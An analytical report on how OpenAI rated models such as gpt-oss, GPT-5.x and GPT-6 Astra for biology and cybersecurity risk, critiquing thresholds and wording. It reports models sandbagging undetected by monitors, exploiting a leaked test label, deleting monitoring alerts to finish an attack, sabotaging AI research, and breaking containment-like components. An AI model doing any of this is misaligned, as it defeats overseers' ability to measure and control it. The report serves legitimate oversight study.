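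When METR asked for the criteria, OpenAI replied that it used a holistic process covering "eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". Including safeguards is odd because version 2 assesses them separately from capability. The same phrase appears in the paper, but there it refers to the overall risk of the release, which does depend on safeguards. OpenAI may have answered METR's question about capability by describing how it assessed overall risk.

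METR raised the matter again after the paper came out. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, meaning thresholds fixed before testing. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen and registered them. Fixing thresholds in advance guards against changing them to suit a result, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to thresholds they haven't seen.

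### The standard OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3. It had rated o3 below High in April, so a model no better than o3 would be below High too. But SecureBio had found ChatGPT agent roughly as capable as o3 on tasks that didn't require searching many sources, and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High.

OpenAI could defend treating ChatGPT agent as High but not gpt-oss. ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at searching the literature and had the highest ProtocolQA score of any model at the time, while gpt-oss was slightly worse than o3 overall. A precautionary threshold just above o3 would therefore separate them. But it would not explain why OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High two days after releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-5-thinking's biology scores were close to o3's.

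OpenAI also seems to have weighed ProtocolQA differently in the two decisions. It called the test "a required component of the assessment" and cited weak protocol debugging as a reason gpt-oss was not High. ChatGPT agent had also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI still treated it as High. "Required" may mean only that OpenAI must run the test. If it means that a model must pass the test to be High, only the precautionary approach can explain ChatGPT agent's rating.

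The larger weakness is the use of o3 as the benchmark. If a model is no better than o3, it is certainly below the High threshold only if o3 is also below it, and OpenAI had not established that in April. OpenAI therefore cleared gpt-oss by comparing it with a model it had rated before adopting its precautionary approach.

OpenAI had one good reason to be more confident about gpt-oss. It had tried harder to find the model's limits, and an attacker in 2025 was unlikely to have better training methods. That supports the statement that it found no evidence of High capability even after malicious fine-tuning. To say that the model "did not reach" High, OpenAI also needed to know how far o3 was from the threshold.

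OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High partly because it expected to update the model. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, because people outside OpenAI can update it with training methods and tools developed after August 2025, and OpenAI cannot stop them.

### The argument from other open models

OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models," because on most tests another open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues said they relied more on this comparison than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publishing the weights.

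This argument is about the consequences of the release, not whether the model is High. Version 2 defines High by comparison with the tools of 2021, so a rival's recent release of a similar model doesn't lower a model's rating. If Kimi K2 were already High, gpt-oss could add almost nothing to it and still be High, while a model well below High could be a large advance on every other open model. The comparison is most useful if OpenAI's rating was wrong, because it suggests the mistake would have done limited extra harm.

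The evidence for it is fairly good. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with the other models. But gpt-oss was significantly better than all of them on TroubleshootingBench, even before the malicious fine-tuning. The model closest to gpt-oss also varied from test to test. An attacker can switch between free models, but a task that needs several skills at once may still be easier with one model that has them all.

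Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking happened to come out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, which also helped OpenAI's case. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1 and found that the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss generally did better. OpenAI ran the comparisons with the two newer models itself, and these were the clearest support for its claim that gpt-oss was not a significant advance.

Wallace and colleagues warned that this reasoning could let a series of releases "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any one of them making a clear jump, and said developers should also consider absolute risk. In July, OpenAI had cited the same idea, that small steps add up, as a reason to treat ChatGPT agent as High. The problem is worse with open models because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Once gpt-oss was available, another developer could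 point to it as evidence that a slightly stronger model added little risk.

### Later wording

OpenAI later put more emphasis on the comparison with other models. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote in the abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference instead ends with the belief that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". Both versions describe o3 as below High and do not mention the precautionary ratings that OpenAI had since given to models of similar ability.

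On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which it had made by training the gpt-oss models to label content according to a written policy. The abstract of the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) does not repeat the August claim that the model "did not reach High capability" or give any other capability rating. OpenAI used the original gpt-oss models as the baseline for its safety tests and referred readers to the original models' card for details of their development. The August conclusion probably applies to the new models too, since OpenAI had tested gpt-oss after much more dangerous retraining than this, but it would still rely on o3's rating.

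## September 2025 to November 2026: High becomes the default rating in biology

After GPT-5, OpenAI treated nearly every major new model as High in biology. It had first applied the rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Over the following year, OpenAI mostly stopped giving that explanation.

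| Date | Model | OpenAI's words on biology |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | "Like GPT-5, we are treating GPT-5-Codex as High risk" |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | "we are continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "Like other recent models, it is being treated as High capability on biology" |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | "We do not have definitive evidence"; "these models remain on the cusp" |
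| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | "Like other recent models, it is being treated as High capability on biology" |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | "Like other recent models, it is being treated as High capability on biology" |
| 2 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | No verdict |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | "we are continuing to treat gpt-5.4-thinking as High capability" |
| By 24 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | "As we did for GPT-5.5, we are treating this launch as High" (from the June card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5) |
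| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | "the first Instant model that we are treating as High capability" |
| 3 June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Evaluations "met our threshold for High capability while falling below the threshold for Critical" |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | "we are treating Sol, Terra and Luna as High capability" |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "reaches ... the High level"; "precautionarily treated as High" |

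The table leaves out several cards that OpenAI had published by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards or addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Cyber, among others.

### How the hedge dropped out

The hedge was already missing from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. OpenAI reported no new biology tests there and referred readers to the GPT-5 card, which still contained the hedge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) did much the same. Both documents are short supplements, so OpenAI could fairly say that the doubts in the GPT-5 card still applied without being repeated.

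That defence is weaker for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) includes results from five biology tests. The model scored 77 percent on the tacit knowledge test, just under the expert consensus of 80 percent. On ProtocolQA, which involves finding errors in laboratory protocols, it scored below the median expert's 42 percent. OpenAI did not say what these results implied about the rating, only that the model was High "like other recent models".

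On 11 December, OpenAI restored the hedge in the GPT-5.2 card, saying again that it had no definitive evidence of a High capability and that its models "remain on the cusp". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex and came out a week later, drops the hedge and repeats the November wording. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) uses the same wording and applies the phrase "definitive evidence" only to cybersecurity, which OpenAI was rating High for the first time.

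The clearest comparison is between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI began both biology assessments with the same sentence, stating that it was "treating this launch as High capability". In December, it followed that sentence with the hedge for GPT-5.2. In March, it left the hedge out of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and went straight on to explain why it tests biology more than chemistry.

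The test results had hardly changed in between. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored "slightly above prior models" on TroubleshootingBench, the test built from scientists' own unpublished protocols. Every model was still below the expert consensus on ProtocolQA, though one may have passed the median expert, since OpenAI said in December that all the models were below both but in March mentioned only the consensus. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the consensus only if OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, which was also true of GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported no new trial with novices.

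OpenAI published no explanation of why it stopped expressing doubt. It also didn't claim to be more certain, since "treating" a model as High is still a decision about safeguards. But someone who starts with the GPT-5.4 card will see the High rating without learning that OpenAI had doubted whether a similar model was High three months earlier.

The phrase "like other recent models" bases a model's rating on the ratings of earlier models. This reasoning can be sound, because the 2021 baseline is fixed, so any equally capable successor to a High model is also High. But the earlier ratings trace back to GPT-5, which OpenAI had rated High mainly to prepare for future updates. The later ratings were therefore based on a precaution, and none of the cards established that GPT-5 had the capability.

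OpenAI also switched between "High capability" and "High risk". It used "High risk" for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1, and both phrases for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. It had gone back to "High capability" by GPT-5.4. "High risk" is misleading because the rating doesn't account for safeguards.

### When the fast models were included

OpenAI's Instant models are built to reply quickly, with little or no reasoning beforehand. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI applied the High rating to the reasoning model and gave no biology rating for the fast model. In a document covering both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, it wrote that it was treating "GPT-5.1" as High, without saying whether it meant both. GPT-5.1 Instant could also switch reasoning on automatically, which made the distinction between fast and reasoning models less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no Preparedness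 section.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described the model as the first Instant model OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity and biology. This most naturally means that OpenAI had not treated GPT-5.1 Instant as High, although it could also mean that no earlier Instant model was High in both categories at once. OpenAI then gave the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models, so a High rating in biology now did little to distinguish OpenAI's models from one another.

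### Whether any model "reaches" High

In parts of two system cards, OpenAI went further than "treating" a model as High. The earlier card covers GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology that OpenAI offers only to approved research organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the model's biology evaluations "met our threshold for High capability", but later returns to "treating this launch as High capability".

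The stronger sentence is about test scores, which don't determine the rating by themselves. OpenAI had trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, so refusals distorted its scores less. It matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology test except the virology one. But OpenAI again tested only what the model could answer or design, and reported no trial of what a novice could do with its help.

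OpenAI's most direct statement opens the Preparedness section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI writes there that it "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity and "the High level in the Biological and Chemical category". It had also used "determined" for its finding about o3.

In the biology assessment, however, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating Astra as High capability" and that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". It added that laboratory studies of uplift "may ultimately change this conclusion". This differs from saying that Astra reaches High, because a precautionary rating means OpenAI has not determined that it does. The assessment is the better guide of the two passages because it contains the evidence. In it, OpenAI also named a kind of result that could lead it to withdraw a High rating, and it had not named one for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.

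### Three passes out of four, on ageing tests

OpenAI based its conclusion on four tests. It counted each refusal as a success in the adjusted score, to avoid underestimating a model that knew an answer but declined to give it.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
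| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds. But OpenAI thought two of those three tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, might be saturated and was considering retiring both. "Saturated" is a surprising word for TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI had introduced only 13 months earlier and on which Astra answered fewer than half the questions correctly. OpenAI may have meant that its recent models all pass the threshold, or that many of the remaining questions are flawed, but it didn't explain.

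The tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI handled refusals. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and counting refusals as successes raised that to 54, so it apparently refused 16. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86 percent. That is above the threshold, but the margin of error on 44 questions is about 10 points.

Counting refusals as successes also means that safety training can make a model look more dangerous. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt in the long-form biorisk test, which OpenAI had called close to saturation since February 2025. The test did not appear in the GPT-5.2 card three weeks later. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the Astra card, where it attributed some very large jumps in the model's scores mostly to safety training. It could have avoided the problem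 by reporting scores from a helpful-only model, as it did for most of the Critical tests.

That leaves virology as the only test Astra passed that OpenAI didn't suspect of being saturated. Astra cleared the threshold easily, but so had much older models. In SecureBio's own runs of its virology test for the GPT-5 card, o3 scored 42 percent. By the threshold OpenAI used for Astra, o3 would have passed in April 2025, when OpenAI said that o3 did not reach High.

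Astra failed ProtocolQA, the test that OpenAI had called "a required component of the assessment" when it found that gpt-oss was not High. Astra scored about the same as the median scientist, who scored 42 percent, and below the threshold of 54 percent. OpenAI had previously called 54 percent the expert consensus, but in the Astra card it called the same figure "80th-percentile expert performance."

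These scores are consistent with High capability but can't establish it. OpenAI believes that a main obstacle for novices is learning laboratory skills, and all four tests measure written knowledge of those skills. It mentioned "previous wet-lab uplift studies" as part of its evidence, which could provide direct evidence of whether Astra "reaches" High, but gave no results from them in the biology assessment.

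### Critical becomes the open question

Once OpenAI applies High safeguards to every new model, the High tests have little effect on its decisions. A Critical rating, however, might still require OpenAI to halt development. In biology, the Critical rating covers models that let experts develop highly dangerous novel threats or that can complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without a human.

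For Astra, OpenAI kept one existing test for the Critical rating and added three that use unpublished laboratory data, which a model cannot look up. All four measure how well the model predicts experimental results, as a stand-in for its ability to design something new. The scores in brackets are from a helpful-only version of the model.

| Test | Measure | Astra | Provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
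| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | Rank correlation (1 is a perfect ranking) | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | R² (share of the variation explained) | 0.40 (0.35) | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | Composite score | 0.42 (0.45) | 0.75 |
| Phage–plasmid Co-evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 13.13 (12.58) | 9.40 |

No score crossed its threshold, and OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical". Like "treating as High", this phrase describes a decision and is weaker than saying that Astra is below Critical.

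Astra came much closer to the threshold on the AAV test than on the co-evolution test. The AAV test concerns a virus shell used in gene therapy. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra covered about three quarters of the distance from that baseline to the threshold. The co-evolution score is higher when a model gives less probability to the mutations that actually appeared. If the score is an average per mutation using natural logarithms, as is usual, the threshold corresponds to giving each mutation a probability of about 1 in 12,000. The helpful-only version gave about 1 in 290,000, so its probabilities would have to be roughly 24 times higher to reach the threshold.

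Astra was also barely ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored almost the same on the AAV test (0.529) and the ACE2 test (0.43). Astra did improve on SHP2, where Sol scored 0.30. On these tests, at least, OpenAI's models were not moving quickly towards the thresholds.

How much the negative results mean depends on where OpenAI set those thresholds. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult" for each of the three new tests. It chose these thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for co-evolution it also used a baseline built from mutations that had recurred in other experiments. OpenAI does not report what it asked the experts, how much they disagreed, or how many of the four thresholds a model must cross to be rated Critical.

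The AAV threshold would have to fall by only 12 percent for Astra to meet it, while the SHP2 threshold would have to fall by a third and the ACE2 threshold by 40 percent. The overall finding is therefore fairly robust to moderate disagreement among experts, except on AAV. OpenAI expects to change the thresholds and methods as it learns more.

SHP2 is the best evidence of the four that Astra lacks a Critical capability, because it comes closest to Righetti's standard of clear failure on an easier task. The model receives the measured effects of about half of the mutations in SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and predicts the rest. OpenAI considers this a more constrained problem than open-ended design, but Astra's predictions explained only 40 percent of the variation.

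But the four tests cover only part of the definition of Critical. None of them measures "creative ideation", which OpenAI named as another important bottleneck, or whether a model could complete the whole process without a human. OpenAI said it was working to cover more ways a model could be dangerous. It also found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without monitors reliably noticing, which weakens any negative result.

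OpenAI handled uncertainty differently at the two levels. It gave the High rating as a precaution after three passes, two of them on tests it no longer fully trusted, but withheld the Critical rating after four failures on tests with provisional thresholds. Both choices are defensible because the results differed. But OpenAI has not published a rule for how much doubt would justify a precautionary Critical rating in biology, and such a rating would burden the company far more than another High.

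### The two tests OpenAI retired

OpenAI also reported Astra's results on two older Critical tests for the last time. It said it had been working to replace the tests before it began testing Astra, so it did not drop them in response to Astra's scores, which were low.

In the protein binding test, the model saw five similar candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test's software containing the phrase "single_true".

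Astra scored 0.0 percent, as did its helpful-only version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. All three scores are below the 20 percent expected from guessing at random, assuming one binder. Astra's zero probably reflects how it handled the format, for instance by naming several candidates, as much as its knowledge of proteins. The leaked label could also have raised a model's score without any improvement in its biology, and OpenAI's threshold of 30 percent was only 10 points above guessing.

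The other test asked the model to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to particular proteins, and compared its designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 11.27 percent of the comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7 percent, both below the 90 percent threshold. The scoring was flawed because OpenAI judged the designs using BPNet, a family of models that predict binding, and never checked them in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that as its models improved, it would be harder to tell whether they had learned more biology or had learned to exploit BPNet's mistakes.

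The thresholds for these tests had also changed. In June, OpenAI had set them at 50 percent for protein binding and an 80 percent win rate for DNA design. It chose 50 percent because, it argued, errors compound over the many steps of a biological project, so a model would need a fairly high success rate at each step to be dangerous. By September, it said the past thresholds were 30 and 90 percent, citing a survey of 20 experts. Astra would have failed both tests under either set of thresholds, but a stronger model might not.

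### SecureBio's results for Astra

SecureBio tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's production classifiers switched off. Astra scored 57.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It scored 65.9 percent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5 percent, and 61.6 percent on World-Class Biology, below Sol's 67.6 percent. Its three scores are 12 to 17 points higher than gpt-5-thinking's in August 2025, but the comparison is rough because Astra's scores exclude the questions it refused.

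The more relevant results for Critical come from longer tasks that the model carries out itself. On ReproBAIT, which tests whether a model can rebuild biological AI models from published papers, the helpful-only Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models SecureBio had tested, two versions of Astra were the first to produce "designable proteins" within the time and computing limits. On Advanced Screening Evasion, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726, but it gave the first answer to receive full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's reviewers doubted that answer's efficiency and reliability, and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

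OpenAI's four tests mostly measure how well a model predicts experimental results. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor on three of them, and Astra improved on only one. SecureBio found larger gains when it asked Astra to build and use biological tools. An expert trying to develop a novel threat would probably benefit from both abilities, so OpenAI's current tests could miss some progress towards Critical.

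## November 2025 to November 2026: cybersecurity, from "does not reach High" to "meets" Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings started rising later than its biology ratings, but they rose further. In November 2025, OpenAI still placed its best hacking model below High. Less than ten months later, it declared GPT-6 Astra Critical.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's words on cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
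| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | "very capable in the cybersecurity domain but does not reach High capability" |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | The same words |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High because "we cannot rule out the possibility" |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High; "do not reach" Critical |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" |
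| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Classified as Critical |

Hacking is easier to test than biology. An attack on a computer either takes control of it or fails, and testers can check the result without recruiting novices or running laboratory experiments. The main difficulty is finding test targets as well protected as real ones.

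### "Very capable", but below High

A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating whole attacks, or by automating the search for useful flaws and the writing of code to exploit them. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers always needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI matched a test to each skill.

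- Professional capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges are puzzles in which the model breaks into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string. The model gets up to 12 attempts at each.
- CVE-Bench asks the model to find and exploit real flaws in web applications without a description of the flaw. OpenAI counts the success rate of single attempts, as a measure of consistency.
- Cyber Range consists of complete attacks on simulated networks. The model gets 16 attempts at each scenario, and one success is a pass.

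The CTF score had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). On Cyber Range, GPT-5 had failed all four scenarios for which OpenAI gave results, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight and partly solved a seventh. OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it fills its context window (the amount of text it can handle at one time).

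OpenAI still said the model fell short of its thresholds on both CTF and CVE-Bench. It argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale attacks. The card's text gives no figure for either threshold, so a reader can't tell whether 76 percent came close.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, supported the verdict. It found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was no better at hacking than GPT-5, and possibly slightly worse. The new model solved none of the six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. But Irregular hadn't made full use of compaction, the main source of the gains in OpenAI's own tests, so its results probably understate the model's ability.

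"Does not reach High" was better supported here than it had been for o3 in biology, because OpenAI reported that the model fell short on some tests it considered easier than a real operation. The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not met the criteria for High. It also asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and a look at whether AI could cause harm in cybersecurity in ways the framework doesn't describe.

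As it had in biology, OpenAI added a forecast to its verdict, saying it expected models "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". On 10 December it said it was planning "as though each new model could reach" High. Axios presented this statement about preparation as a prediction in its headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

OpenAI also changed its description of High in the December post. The new description covered models that can either develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion sounds closer to the framework's definition of Critical. The second is easier to meet than the framework's definition of High, which concerns automating attacks and removing bottlenecks, not assisting attackers.

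Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex. The company advertised "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" and repeated its November rating and forecast word for word.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: High because OpenAI could not rule it out

The forecast came true, in a sense, on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first launch "treated as" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but took a precautionary approach because it could not rule that out.

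OpenAI had used only the first of those phrases in its July 2025 biology rating of ChatGPT agent. Using both makes clear that the model could be on either side of the threshold.

OpenAI also gave a clearer reason than it had in biology. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", scores on CTF, CVE-Bench and Cyber Range that serve as early warnings. OpenAI regards excelling on all three as necessary for High but not sufficient. This is close to a published decision rule, which OpenAI has never given for biology. However, OpenAI did not state the thresholds, which makes the rule less useful.

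It is less clear what had changed since December. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the CTF challenges, and on CVE-Bench it scored 90 percent against 87. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each. If it did the same for both models, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which is within the margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had missed High for lack of "operational consistency", which it tests with CVE-Bench. If the threshold lay between 87 and 90 percent, the first High rating in cybersecurity depended on a gap that chance could easily produce. OpenAI may have considered other evidence of consistency, but it doesn't mention any.

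The large improvement was on Cyber Range.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range, scenarios passed | 47% | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular, network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, including three that no earlier model had solved. In one of them, it worked out unprompted that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, analysed it and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them key details. (The 47 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking is too low. The card shows no result for that model on four scenarios, and the percentage counts them as failures.)

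The model also found routes that OpenAI hadn't intended, which is better evidence of real hacking ability than another solved puzzle would be. In one scenario it set off too many alarms, found a key to the monitoring system that had been left accessible by mistake, deleted the alerts and finished the attack. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model kept trying similar things without success.

But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so Cyber Range shows what a model can do at least once and is weak evidence of consistency, which OpenAI had found lacking in December. The simulated networks also have less clutter than real ones and mostly have nobody defending them. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario that focused most directly on evading defences.

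Irregular's results show no clear increase in capability. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High in cybersecurity, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, although Irregular ran the two models with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks with many stages. These results fit "cannot rule out" but would not have supported "meets".

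### "Hits" High, and the dispute over SB 53

In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that coming updates to the company's coding models would reach High for the first time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. When GPT-5.3-Codex came out, he announced that it "hits" High, though OpenAI said in the card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

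The imprecise verb in a social media post mattered because the rating now had legal consequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company can still write and change its own framework, but the state's attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks a commitment that is still in effect.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged within days that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) once a model is High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model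 combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

The relevant entry in the framework, which The Decoder reproduces, has one column for risks and another for requirements. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model might get past its monitoring. The requirements column calls for safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading explains why the requirement exists, but The Midas Project's reading is closer to what the document says.

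The reply is harder to accept because OpenAI wrote in its own card that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI also reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found GPT-5.3-Codex much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models and human practitioners were. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do. Apollo's tests were short and sandboxed, so they don't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy in the framework's sense.

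The framework attaches its requirements to the level and does not say whether a precautionary rating triggers them, so OpenAI might instead have argued that it only treated the model as High and never determined that it was. But OpenAI had written in the card that treating the launch as High meant "activating the associated safeguards", which concedes that a precautionary rating does trigger them. The dispute is therefore about which safeguards come with the rating, and it makes little difference whether the model "hits" High or OpenAI "cannot rule out" High.

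### From High to "cannot rule out" Critical

OpenAI's next ratings repeated the earlier pattern one level up. In mid-2026, OpenAI treated the three GPT-5.6 models as High and added that they "do not reach" Critical. It explained that Sol and Terra, the two stronger models, could find flaws and pieces of exploits but had been unable to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against systems with strong protections.

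A model meets the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that expert assessments and tests of Astra over the previous few days had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical. This was probably the fastest OpenAI had ever made a determination public. It published no scores with the announcement, and outsiders cannot judge the determination from the post.

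The post also described GPT-5.6 Sol as having been "assessed at" High. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had said only that it was "treating" Sol as High. As in biology, the description a few months later no longer indicated that the High rating was a precaution.

This time OpenAI acted on "cannot rule out" immediately, before it had decided whether Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted and isolated the model more heavily, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

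### What OpenAI added in August

OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. It said on 1 September that it had gathered more evidence in that time, and described three pieces of it. It gave more detail in the system card two days later.

The first was ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, and tries to turn the flaw into an attack. Astra scored 100 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

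OpenAI didn't trust this score. The flaws are public, so Astra may have learned about them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to take control, and the benchmark still gave it full credit. Even a score of 100 percent without prior knowledge of the flaws would be weak evidence of Critical capability, because the definition concerns flaws that nobody has found yet.

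OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, which largely removes the possibility that Astra remembered them. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, though OpenAI gives the rates only in a chart. The test starts the model from a flaw that someone else has found, and wasn't designed to show whether it can find new ones. The most telling result is therefore that Astra also found two unknown flaws and used them in its attacks.

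The third piece, the expert-led assessments, came closest to the definition. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and on the kernel of an operating system, the core that controls everything else. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research.

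After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several unknown flaws in the kernel and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

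The card includes other large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. In an internal test, Astra broke 10 of 22 software components like those that help contain OpenAI's own models, and Sol broke 1. Almost all of the components had flaws unknown to their makers. On a test of analysing programs without their source code, Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges within four attempts and Sol solved 68.7 percent.

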